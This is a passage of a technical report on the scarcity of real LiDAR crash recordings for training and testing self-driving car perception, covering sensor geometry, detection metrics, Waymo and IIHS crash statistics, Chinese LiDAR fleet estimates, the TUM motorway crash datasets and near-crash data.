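# The scarcity of 3D LiDAR accident data for self-driving cars, and whether simulation can fill the gap

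## LiDAR scans and the uses of accident data

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) is a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures distance from the time each echo takes to return. Many self-driving cars carry several, alongside cameras and radar, because LiDAR measures the position of a surface to within a few centimetres, while software has to estimate it from camera images. The perception software that finds, classifies and tracks objects in this data consists largely of neural networks. Engineers train them on large collections of recorded driving in which people have marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian.

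Nearly all of that driving is uneventful. Crashes, meaning any physical contact between a vehicle and a road user or object that causes damage or injury, are rare, and no large public collection of LiDAR recordings of real crashes exists. Accident data in the full sense would be sensor recordings of the seconds before, during and after a crash, with labels marking what is where. Simulation is the natural substitute because it can produce any number of collisions without hurting anyone. Whether it can fill the gap depends a good deal on what the data is for.

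### How a LiDAR builds a point cloud

The classic automotive LiDAR is a stack of lasers on a spinning base. The Velodyne HDL-64E, the model that Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *LiDARsim*, set out to imitate in software, has 64 pairs of emitter and detector, each pair aimed at a slightly different vertical angle. The stack turns about ten times a second while every laser fires short pulses. When a pulse hits a surface, a little of the light comes back and the electronics time the round trip. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, give the distance as

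r = cΔt / 2n

where c is the speed of light, Δt the delay and n the refractive index of air, which is close enough to 1 to ignore. An echo from a car 50 metres away takes a third of a microsecond. The distance, together with the two angles at which the laser was pointing, fixes one point in space. One full turn, called a sweep, yields about 110,000 points on this sensor, and the set of points is the point cloud. Each point also carries an intensity, the strength of its echo.

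The beams spread out like spokes, so the gaps between them widen with distance, both up and down and from side to side. The number of points on an object therefore falls with the square of its distance. The LiDAR behind nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset from Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, has 32 beams over a vertical field of 40 degrees and returns about 34,000 points per sweep. That puts neighbouring beams roughly 1.3 degrees apart vertically and neighbouring pulses 0.34 degrees apart horizontally. A newer sensor, which Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026), in *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, used to record people for search-and-rescue robots, has 128 beams, but spreads them over 90 degrees. Treating a standing pedestrian as a flat panel 1.7 metres high and half a metre wide, and supposing that every pulse returns, gives these counts per sweep:

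| Distance | 32 beams over 40° | 128 beams over 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 64 points | 114 points |
| 20 m | 16 points | 28 points |
| 40 m | 4 points | 7 points |
| 60 m | 2 points | 3 points |

Real scans contain fewer points than the geometry of the rays predicts; Manivasagam and colleagues found about ten per cent fewer. The received power falls with the square of the distance, and eye-safety rules limit the laser's power, so the sensor misses weak echoes from dark or slanted surfaces. According to *Faraway-Frustum* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), even people cannot tell the shapes of objects apart in a point cloud beyond 60 metres, which a car at 70 miles per hour covers in under two seconds.

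### Boxes, overlap and average precision

Annotators mark an object in a point cloud with a 3D bounding box, which is defined by seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading. The box can turn only about its vertical axis, which becomes a problem when a car rolls over. A detector outputs boxes in the same format, each with a confidence score.

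To decide whether a predicted box is right, many benchmarks use intersection-over-union (IoU), the volume that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the volume that they cover together. If a car is 4 metres long, 2 wide and 1.5 high, and the predicted box has the right size and heading but sits half a metre too far forward, the two boxes share 10.5 cubic metres and together cover 13.5, so the IoU is 0.78. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) sets a threshold of 0.7 for vehicles in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection from the robotaxi company Waymo. The predicted box would pass, but an error of a full metre would lower the IoU to 0.6 and fail.

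Suppose the detector returns five boxes that, in order of falling confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, and it misses one of the four real cars. Going down the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of real cars found so far. After two boxes, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5; after four, both are 0.75. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where the precision used at each recall is the highest reached at that recall or any higher one. Here AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the object classes.

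Benchmarks score detections differently, so a nuScenes mAP of 0.6 is not equivalent to a Waymo AP of 0.6. Caesar and colleagues dropped IoU for nuScenes because it penalizes small objects too heavily. For example, a box half a metre to one side of a pedestrian half a metre wide has an IoU of zero. They instead count a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground, and average the scores over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

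Both benchmarks also exclude objects that the sensors missed entirely. The current nuScenes protocol excludes any object without a LiDAR or radar return, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), and Sun and colleagues ignore labels that contain no LiDAR points. Failing to detect a pedestrian whom every beam missed therefore doesn't lower a detector's mAP, though that pedestrian may be the one a car hits. Detectors also do worse on distant objects that are counted. In Sun and colleagues' baseline, AP for pedestrians was 71.3 (out of 100) within 30 metres, 60.1 between 30 and 50 metres, and 47.0 beyond that. Later detectors score higher, but they still receive fewer points from objects farther away.

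### Before, during and after contact

In the seconds before a collision, the objects in a scan look ordinary but move unusually. One car runs a red light while another enters the junction, or a driver turns left across oncoming traffic, and their paths converge. Two cars approaching head-on, each at 50 kilometres per hour, get 2.8 metres closer during every tenth-of-a-second sweep. If the 32-beam sensor records four points on a pedestrian at 40 metres, it records only 16 at 20 metres, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers the distance between in less than a second and a half. Training data rarely contains such fast approaches at close range; the nuScenes cars averaged 16 kilometres per hour.

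In a frontal impact, the bodywork crushes in about a tenth of a second, so a LiDAR captures it in one or two sweeps. Each sweep also mixes earlier and later stages of the collision because the beams reach different parts of the scene at different moments. Points from the two vehicles are hard to separate, a crushed car no longer fills the bounding box that fitted it a moment earlier, and no upright box correctly fits a car halfway through a roll.

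The aftermath is the longest part of an accident and looks least like normal traffic. In *Towards Vision Zero*, Zimmer, Greer and colleagues (2025) recorded real motorway crashes with roadside cameras and LiDARs, and their scenes include overturning and burning vehicles. The same group's *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) also lists a variety of emergency vehicles and drivers who failed to notice stopped traffic. A car on its roof or lying across two lanes exposes surfaces that LiDAR training scans almost never contain, such as the underbody, the upturned wheels or a crumpled front.

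Debris is harder still because it is small. The best evidence comes from *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025), which used a 128-beam LiDAR to scan unexpected objects on ordinary roads. The team placed the objects themselves in 68 of the 70 sequences and deliberately left out collisions. A typical object averaged fewer than 50 points and was less than a metre high. Networks trained on normal driving tended to assign these objects to familiar classes with high confidence. This is worse than an uncertain mistake, which could prompt the rest of the system to be careful.

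People lying on the road are hard to detect because they return few LiDAR points and have an unfamiliar shape. Someone lying across the lane is perhaps 25 centimetres high, and at 40 metres the beams of the 32-beam sensor are 90 centimetres apart vertically, so most single sweeps would miss the person entirely. Even when enough points land, the detector has to recognise the pose. Kramer and colleagues trained several detectors with and without lying people in the training set. Without them, AP for lying people fell to near zero for every detector. It was low even with them, and CenterPoint, a LiDAR-only detector, reached 23.8 on lying people against 62.5 on people walking. The recordings come from rescue scenes, within 30 metres of the sensor, so the figures do not carry over directly to a road. They do suggest that a detector trained on upright pedestrians cannot be relied on to recognise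 a fallen one.

### What each use of accident data requires

*Training perception.* A detector needs labelled examples of the unusual shapes, at many distances and from the height of a car's sensors. It needs only a very short sequence of scans. Caesar and colleagues allow detectors half a second of past data, and in their tests a detector improved from 21.9 to 28.8 mAP when it combined ten sweeps instead of one, with most of the gain coming from the first five. Training data can also leave out the moment of contact, which lasts a sweep or two and is over before most decisions about it could matter. The next car has to detect the wreck left on the carriageway. Researchers can collect much of this data without a crash, by laying a bumper on a closed road, towing an overturned car to a test track, or asking volunteers to lie down.

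*Predicting collisions.* This use depends on the order of events. *DeepAccident* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as forecasting whether a collision will happen and, if so, when, where and between whom. Its standard model takes one second of observations and looks two seconds ahead, and each of its simulated scenarios stops at the collision, so the aftermath is missing. Looking further ahead is much harder. On an accuracy score that runs to 100, the two-second model reached 61.9. A model forecasting four seconds ahead reached 35.4, and only 10.2 on samples taken four seconds before impact. These results come from simulated camera images, but LiDAR data would have to meet the same requirements. Recordings have to start several seconds before contact, follow each road user continuously, and come with many similar scenes without a collision, so that a model can learn what separates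 the two.

Near-crashes can supply part of this data. In a near-crash, only a late or hard evasive action prevents a collision. A glossary from the National Academies Press suggests braking above 0.5 g or cornering above 0.4 g as a guide. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) studied 100 instrumented cars and found 10 to 15 times as many near-crashes as crashes. LiDAR can capture near-crashes from fixed sites. *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026), for example, reviews near-misses between road users in scans taken ten times a second.

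Near-crashes stand in for some crashes better than others. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated 2,000 near-crashes by severity and found them informative for modelling moderate and high-severity events, but modelling extreme crashes still needs work. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, Guo and colleagues found that the driver reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. A model trained only on near-crashes therefore learns mostly from cases where somebody noticed in time. Near-crashes also add little to perception training because they leave no wreck.

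Testing a complete driving system requires an environment that responds to what the system does. If a company replays the LiDAR recording of a real crash to new software, and the software brakes half a second earlier than the original car did, the recording is wrong from then on, because it shows the world from a place where the car no longer is. Manivasagam and colleagues make this objection to testing on recorded data. They add that a test track lets the car act but allows few scenarios, and that the dangerous ones are hard to run safely or ethically. The tester needs a simulation that computes new sensor data for wherever the car has gone, with other road users who behave plausibly when it gets there. Real crash recordings are still useful as starting points for scenarios and for checking whether the simulated world behaves like the real one.

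### Three kinds of simulator and two tests

An engine-based simulator computes sensor data from hand-built 3D models of streets, vehicles and people. The usual example is CARLA, the open driving simulator in which Wang and colleagues staged their crashes. A reconstruction-based simulator rebuilds recorded drives in 3D and replays them with changes. Manivasagam and colleagues' LiDARsim does this with more than 25,000 objects, mostly vehicles, scanned on real streets. A generative simulator, or world model, is a neural network that produces new sensor data from learned patterns. Waymo (2026) adapted one from Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to output camera and LiDAR data, including scenes its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado. Waymo argues that with pure reconstruction, the images break down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, as a car avoiding a crash will.

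All three suffer to some degree from the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a model trained or tested on simulated data is used on real data. A simulated scan may have too many points on a windscreen or lack the ragged edges of a real scan, and a network can learn to rely on these flaws.

Simulated crashes therefore have to pass two tests before they can replace real ones. Adding simulated scans to the training data must make a detector or predictor better on real scans, and a simulated car must avoid collisions, or fail to, in the same situations as the real car would. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. Scans with crude reflections might still teach a detector to recognize an overturned van. A simulator with scans indistinguishable from real ones might still make the brakes take effect too soon on a wet road, and so pass a car that would have hit the van.

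## How many crashes LiDAR-equipped fleets have recorded

Waymo's robotaxis have the largest published crash record of any fleet that carries LiDAR. Waymo's public data hub lists 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) through June 2026. About 34% of them were in Phoenix, 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area and 25% in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The cars scan their surroundings whenever they drive, so the number of crashes they have had is the upper limit on how many Waymo could have recorded from a car involved.

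| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 180 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 79 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | about 13 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 |

The rows overlap, since a crash that fires an airbag may also injure someone. Airbag crashes are the most useful measure for accident data, because an airbag fires only in a substantial impact and nobody has to judge how bad the crash was. In about 66 of the 79 airbag crashes, airbags fired only in other vehicles, but those crashes were not necessarily minor. When one car rear-ends another, the striking car's front airbags may fire while the struck car's usually do not, and Waymo's cars are mostly the ones struck.

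The counts come from reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The agency's 2021 Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes of vehicles running on automation. The order covered any physical contact with the vehicle, however slight, until its third amendment introduced a minimum level of property damage in June 2025. Many of the reported events are so minor that most people wouldn't call them accidents. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

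Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026). The robotaxi was standing still in 82 of those 186 crashes, and just over 80% caused no apparent injury.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark starts from police crash records in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road that its cars use, excluding freeways, and divide the number of crashed vehicles by the miles people drove there. They count vehicles rather than crashes because each of the fleet's crashes involves only one Waymo. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles, and the second rate is comparable to a robotaxi's. It is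 also the right rate for counting recordings, since each LiDAR-equipped car that crashes can yield one.

The researchers next adjust for location. Crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city, so they weight the human rate in each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Finally, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, they divide the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

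Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. Nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported, so the airbag benchmark is uncorrected and that comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage. Waymo also had to report scrapes that a human driver wouldn't bother to report, which is why the headline comparisons use injuries and airbags and ignore dents. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, and those in which its car was legally parked, to match how police files count vehicles.

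Some differences between Waymo and human drivers remain uncorrected. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, because the mileage data for human drivers are yearly averages. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles in the state without a passenger. Empty cars lower the injury rate even if Waymo drives no better, because they have nobody inside to injure. This doesn't affect the airbag rate, since Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board.

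Waymo assesses its own crash record. Its researchers published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can recompute the crash counts from federal reports, so it would be hard for the company to leave out a serious crash. But the mileage figures come only from Waymo.

### The IIHS count

For its own comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reviewed by hand the federal reports from all companies for July 2021 to December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Companies often file several reports on one crash, and two companies may both have to report it, so the 1,692 records covered only 977 incidents. The team then removed those that happened on private property or with the automation switched off, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. That left 736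 incidents.

The three authors read the written description of each of these incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159, or 22%. Sixty-four of those involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

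Judging whether a crash was reportable is subjective, and companies had redacted parts of nearly every description. As a check, the authors compared their ratings with mentions of police involvement, which appeared in the reports for 68% of the crashes they had rated reportable and 16% of the others. The ratings therefore have some basis, and the authors think they err on the side of counting too many Waymo crashes. The authors assessed the crashes independently but again had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies don't publish driverless miles, so nobody outside them can work out their crash rates.

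The two studies' overall results on injuries are close, with 81% fewer at IIHS and 82% at Waymo, but their crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco differ widely. The IIHS rate there is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Applying Waymo's 47% correction for unreported crashes raises it to 1.87, whereas Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71. The correction is not the cause, because applying it to the IIHS rates for Phoenix and Los Angeles gives figures within a few per cent of Waymo's benchmarks. The gap is probably due to location, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the crowded streets where its cars do most of their driving. I think Waymo's approach is considerably better in principle, but the size of its advantage over human drivers in San Francisco depends heavily on that weighting.

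### From crashes to recordings

A 20-second recording, the length of a scene in nuScenes, is enough to capture the approach, the impact and the start of the aftermath. At ten sweeps a second, each crash would give 200 sweeps, and Waymo's 79 airbag crashes would give 15,800. That total overstates the variety of the data, because neighbouring sweeps are nearly identical and all of them come from only 79 accidents.

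They are also an odd selection of accidents. Waymo's breakdown by type shows how many airbag crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Type of airbag crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 57 | 34 |
| Secondary (follows an earlier collision) | 30 | 19 |
| Intersection | 241 | 12 |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 23 | 3 |
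| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 |
| All others | 9 | 2 |

More than half of the human drivers' crashes happen at intersections, and these crashes are the most useful for training a model to predict collisions. Waymo's cars avoid nearly all of them. Most of Waymo's remaining crashes involve other people driving into its cars. In the IIHS sample, 28 of the 64 Waymo cars were stationary just before the crash, and only 11 were the striking vehicle. Crashes with people on foot or on two wheels are even rarer. Over the whole 271.3 million miles, Waymo lists seven injury crashes with pedestrians, nine with cyclists and eight with motorcyclists.

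At 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles, the fleet would need to drive about 3.4 billion miles to record 1,000 of them, the number of scenes in nuScenes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives more than 220 million miles up to the end of March 2026, so the fleet added about 50 million in the following quarter. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported the same pace in late October. At that pace, 3.4 billion miles would take 17 years. By early December the fleet has probably had another 20 or 25 airbag crashes since the hub's last update, too few to change the estimate much.

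Seventeen years is too pessimistic because the fleet is growing. It covered about 40 million driverless miles in 2024 and now covers five times as many in a year. If the yearly distance doubled every year from here, the thousandth airbag crash would come around 2030. But as Waymo's software gets safer, its crash data accumulates more slowly. A fleet that crashed as often as the human benchmark would reach a thousand airbag crashes in only 620 million miles, or about three years at today's pace.

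The federal reports leave out one potentially large source of data, the scans that robotaxis take of other people's accidents as they drive past. These scans can be used to train a detector to recognize wrecks. Companies don't have to report crashes their cars weren't involved in, so there is no public count of such scans.

### Cars that people buy

Robotaxis are a small part of the LiDAR on the road. If one million private cars with LiDAR each drove 10,000 miles a year and crashed as often as Waymo's human benchmark, they would cover 10 billion miles and have about 16,000 airbag crashes a year. That is about 200 times as many as Waymo has had in its whole driverless history.

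The assumed rate is on the high side. It comes from city streets, whereas private cars cover much of their distance on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer. It also includes crashes in which only the other vehicle's airbag fired. The benchmark for crashes that fire the car's own airbags is 1.06 per million miles, which gives about 10,600 a year for the million cars. Huawei's *Mobility Safety Report* gives a similar rate for Chinese drivers. It estimates that an average driver goes 1.8 million kilometres between collisions severe enough to fire the airbags or other passive safety systems, which is 0.89 per million miles, or 8,900 a year for the million cars.

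Several million cars have LiDAR, nearly all of them Chinese. In its *Automotive LiDAR Industry Report, 2023* (2023), ResearchInChina expected more than 350,000 cars with factory-fitted LiDAR in China that year, and it later counted 1.53 million sensors for 2024. China Daily cites 3.24 million for 2025. The supplier figures in Bohao's *Rankings of ADAS component suppliers in China* (2026) add up to 3.82 million for January to September 2026. The total is about 8.9 million sensors.

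Some cars carry more than one LiDAR, so there are fewer cars than sensors. The best guide is Gasgoo's *Is LiDAR No Longer Necessary in the Automotive Sector?*, which puts the main LiDARs fitted in China in 2025 at 2.76 million, or 85% of that year's sensors. A car normally has one main unit, so applying the same share to the running total of sensors gives 7.6 million cars. Cars with several sensors may have become more common in 2026, so seven million is a safer round figure. The rest of the world adds little, because Chinese carmakers installed 92% of the LiDARs fitted to cars and robotaxis worldwide in 2024, according to All About Industries.

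Seven million cars, each driven 10,000 miles a year, would have about 62,000 severe collisions annually at the rate Huawei estimates for the average Chinese driver. This calculation is only an illustration, but Huawei's figures also allow an estimate of crashes that have already happened. The company supplies a driver-assistance system called ADS to many car brands. The system combines LiDAR, radar and cameras and is in more than two million vehicles, according to 凤凰网's *余承东：华为乾崑ADS已避免潜在碰撞超537万次，装车量破200万台* (2026). By late November 2026, these vehicles had driven 50.9 billion kilometres, 18.3 billion of them with the assistance switched on, according to 快科技's *靳玉志：华为乾崑智驾ADS累计行驶里程超183亿公里* (2026).

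Huawei reports one severe collision per 9.48 million kilometres with assistance and one per 5.85 million without it. Dividing the distances driven by these rates gives about 1,900 collisions in assisted driving and 5,600 in manual driving, or 7,500 in total. This estimate is rough because the rates cover a recent twelve months, while the distances go back years. Huawei also has a commercial interest in looking safe, but if its cars crash more often than it states, then more crashes have happened in front of its sensors. At the national average rate, the same distance would have produced about 28,000 collisions.

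The number of severe crashes captured by LiDAR is lower than 7,500 for two reasons. Huawei's totals cover every model with ADS, and it does not give the share that has a LiDAR. The main LiDAR on a consumer car also faces forward, unlike the all-round sensors of a robotaxi, so a car struck from behind may have no scan of the vehicle that hit it. Even if these limits together removed three-quarters of the 7,500, almost 1,900 severe crashes would remain, more than 20 times Waymo's total.

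Huawei also counts 7.18 million cases in which its system braked or steered to avoid a collision, roughly one for every 7,100 kilometres driven. Some of these must be near-crashes that could train a collision predictor, but it is unclear how many, because the count includes every activation and an emergency brake can also fire at a harmless object.

Some accidents are rare even at this scale. Teoh and colleagues found 2,435 single-vehicle rollovers in 222 billion miles of human driving, or one every 91 million miles. At that rate, seven million cars would have fewer than 800 a year, across all kinds of roads, weather and vehicles. A carmaker with a tenth of those cars would have about 80.

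The rarity of crashes largely explains why researchers have none in the data they collect themselves. A university team with ten LiDAR cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would wait about six years for one airbag crash at the human benchmark rate, and would presumably try to avoid it. Rarity also explains why even the largest robotaxi company has only dozens of severe crashes to study. But cars with LiDAR have almost certainly had a thousand severe crashes already, so rarity cannot explain why nobody outside the car industry can download recordings of that many. That depends on what the manufacturers keep and what they are willing to release.

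## Public datasets that contain real crashes

The LiDAR datasets that most researchers use to train detectors contain no labelled crashes. Zimmer and colleagues note this about KITTI (2012), nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. *VZCrash* (Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo and colleagues, 2026) states that nuScenes contains no crashes at all.

The 1,000 scenes in nuScenes cover about 55 miles. At the crash rate in Waymo's human benchmark, an average driver has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of an airbag crash over that distance. A similar dataset a thousand times larger would still probably contain no serious crash.

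Researchers have therefore built separate crash datasets, but nearly all are video. Zimmer and colleagues compare 16 public ones, and only two include point clouds. These are DeepAccident, whose crashes are simulated, and their own dataset.

### The Munich motorway recordings

The Technical University of Munich (TUM) runs a three-kilometre test field on and around the A9 motorway, with sensors on gantries and poles. In 2025, Zimmer and colleagues published two datasets containing crashes recorded there. Both list the same sensors on the same two gantries, so the recordings probably overlap.

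| | TUM Traffic Accident | Accid3nD |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 10 | 12 |
| Labelled frames | 48,144 | 111,945 |
| 3D boxes | 93,012 | 2,634,233 |
| 3D boxes per frame | 1.9 | 23.5 |
| Frames per second | 10 | 25 |

The frame count for TUM Traffic Accident is doubtful. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* gives 48,144 frames, but the TUM Traffic Dataset project's page gives 8,944 for the same ten sequences. The smaller number is more likely to be the count of frames with 3D labels, because it would mean about ten boxes per frame. The larger would mean about two, which is very few for a busy 12-lane motorway.

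In Accid3nD, a frame seems to be a single camera image. Zimmer and colleagues report an average of 24 objects "per image frame" and call the 11,924 frames of the test split images. Four cameras at 25 images a second would produce the dataset's 111,945 frames in just under 19 minutes, or about a minute and a half per sequence. If the total also includes point clouds, as they suggest in one version of their abstract, the recordings last only about 15 minutes. Most of the 2.6 million boxes are therefore repeated labels of the same vehicles, made 25 times a second and in more than one camera.

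Nor do all 12 sequences show a crash. In the captions that Zimmer and colleagues give in a supplement, about seven describe an impact:

- A car doing 180 km/h runs into a van that has broken down in the left lane.
- A gust of wind tips over a van and its trailer.
- A driver who is following too closely changes lanes and hits two other vehicles, one of which spins right round.
- A truck changing lanes collides with a car, and both pull over to inspect the damage.
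- Another truck rams a car from the side and sends it spinning.
- A pick-up driver falls asleep at night, crosses three lanes, flies over the guardrail and rolls three times.
- A speeding vehicle hits a broken-down van in the left lane, which may be the first crash again.

Three of the remaining sequences show a van burning on the hard shoulder and the fire engines arriving. One shows the aftermath of an accident, and one shows a traffic jam at night with some bad driving.

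### How much of it is LiDAR data

The abstract of the Accid3nD paper mentions LiDARs in the plural, but the sensor list has four cameras, four radars and one LiDAR. According to the project page, the LiDAR is a Valeo SCALA with 16 layers, a vertical resolution of 0.6 degrees and a horizontal resolution of 0.125 degrees. Its rated range is 200 metres, but the average labelled object is 245 metres from the sensor.

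A car seen from behind is roughly 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high. If every pulse that hits it returns, the LiDAR records this many points per sweep:

| Distance | Points on the back of a car |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 47 |
| 100 m | 12 |
| 150 m | 5 |
| 200 m | 3 |
| 245 m | 2, but beyond the rated range |

The TUM Traffic Dataset team's software, which accompanies the university's recordings, includes examples that train and score LiDAR detectors on boxes with about five points or more. By that standard, a car has enough points to be useful up to about 150 metres. A truck, being larger, stays above five points to the limit of the range.

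The sensor's range is shorter for dark vehicles. The 200-metre rating is for a surface that reflects 80% of the light. Because the echo weakens with the square of the distance, a black car that reflects 10% would fade out at around 70 metres, apart from its number plate and reflectors. The sensor's field of view is also only 133 degrees, so it covers the road on one side of the gantry and records no points from a crash on the other side.

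The labels come mostly from the camera images. A neural network finds vehicles in each image, and a second program, MonoDet3D, estimates a 3D box for each one from that single image. A tracker then links the boxes over time, and people check and correct the result. Where an object has LiDAR points, checkers can see whether its box is in the right place, but at 245 metres they can compare it only with other estimates. The team also left out roll and pitch to keep the labelling rules simple, so the boxes around the overturned van and the tumbling pick-up stay upright.

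The published baselines use cameras too. The best version of MonoDet3D reaches 18.2 mAP, with a box counted as correct at an IoU of 0.1 or more. At that threshold, a box around a four-metre car can be more than three metres too far forward and still pass. The score is surprisingly low for a detector that also produced the first draft of the labels. Perhaps the human checkers moved many of its boxes. The same group also trained a LiDAR detector on recordings from an urban intersection, and it scored 68.5 mAP at the same threshold when combined with cameras. The TUM Traffic Accident project page has a table for 3D detection results, but every entry is still "TBD".

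Nobody has published the number of crash frames with useful LiDAR points, though anyone with the files could count them because the labels store the number of points in each box. The papers' figures give a rough upper limit. A LiDAR running at 25 sweeps a second makes about 28,000 sweeps in 19 minutes, and most of those show ordinary traffic or a stationary scene.

*Enhancing Highway Safety* (Zimmer, Greer and colleagues, 2025) reports that an accident is visible in 2,216 of the 3,725 images used to train and test its crash detector. This is the only explicit count of accident frames. Each image can match at most one sweep. If all four cameras filmed each moment, the 2,216 images correspond to about 550 sweeps, or 22 seconds. A reasonable guess is that a few hundred of these sweeps have five points on the crashed vehicles, but the number depends on how far each crash was from the LiDAR and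 could be close to zero. The complete recordings may add several thousand sweeps of stationary wrecks, but these would be nearly identical to one another.

Even good scans from a gantry could not directly replace scans from a car, because a gantry LiDAR scans roofs from above, while a car's LiDAR scans the sides and rear of a wreck from about two metres up. Accid3nD is a valuable camera dataset of real crashes with 3D labels, but its LiDAR data covers only about seven crashes, recorded from the wrong height and often from too far away.

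### What 128 days of monitoring found

Zimmer and colleagues also ran their crash detector over 128 days of round-the-clock recordings from the same motorway, split into 12,290 segments of 15 minutes each. The system tracked 831,969 vehicles and found 3,748 standing in a driving lane and 138 on the hard shoulder. It flagged 120 breakdowns, four of which were false alarms.

It found one accident. Its rules detect only rear-end collisions, where a vehicle closes too fast on the one ahead. They caught half of the accidents in the team's test data, so the true number was probably higher. The published sequences contain more than one crash, so either the team also used other recordings or the rules missed some.

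If one crash in 128 days were typical, a single site would need about 350 years to record a thousand. Collecting that many sooner would take hundreds of sites, each with more and better LiDARs than this one. Junctions would be better than motorways because far more vehicles cross paths there.

### LiDAR recordings of near-crashes

Other real LiDAR datasets from junctions and test tracks contain no collisions. The *TUMTraf V2X Cooperative Perception Dataset*, from the same university, has 2,000 labelled point clouds recorded simultaneously by roadside sensors and a car. It includes near-misses, traffic violations and U-turns. Because it has the view from a vehicle as well as from above, it is closer to what a self-driving car needs than the motorway recordings are.

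R-LiViT, released in 2025, has 200 short sequences from three German intersections that combine LiDAR with colour and thermal images. About 49% of its labelled road users are on foot or on two wheels, according to *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026). The sequences show everyday traffic, and researchers look for conflicts in them afterwards. *PRISA* (2026) does this by predicting each road user's path and counting the conflicts between paths. It also applies the method, without manual labels, to half an hour of scans from two LiDARs at a junction in Chattanooga, Tennessee.

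Automatic near-miss counts are easy to get wrong. Shang and Li had people check the near-misses their software detected at a New York junction with a 128-beam LiDAR. In an early round, all ten candidates were errors, because the tracker had lost a vehicle and picked it up again as a new one. In a later round, one of three candidates was a real near-miss, between a truck and a bicycle, but even then the clearance measurement was unreliable. The time to collision, meaning how long the two would take to meet if neither changed speed or direction, fell below one second. But a measure that covered only the direction of travel stayed above the usual braking thresholds, because the danger came from the side.

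The US Department of Transportation instead staged conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists. Its contractors recorded them at a closed test intersection in McLean, Virginia, between October 2023 and March 2024, as Traffic Technology Today reported. Twenty roadside sensors, including two LiDARs, covered the scene by day and by night. No real pedestrian or cyclist was at risk of a collision, according to the *Intersection Safety Challenge Stage 1B Sample*, and the data has no labels. A staged dangerous approach can be repeated as often as necessary. But the scenario's designers also decide how everyone in it behaves, and a scripted pedestrian does not hesitate or misjudge a gap the way a real one does.

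### Predicting collisions without crash data

A system that warns of collisions does not have to learn from crashes at all. It can calculate where everyone is going and check whether they will meet. Al-Shimaysawee, Al-Dabbagh and Jabbar (2026), in *Infrastructure-Based LiDAR Collision Detection Using Trajectory Prediction and Geometric Intersection Analysis*, built such a system for a roadside LiDAR because labelled crash scans are so scarce. It processes each sweep in the following steps:

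1. It deletes the points on the ground, then every point within 0.3 metres of a reference scan of the empty junction. What is left should be moving objects.
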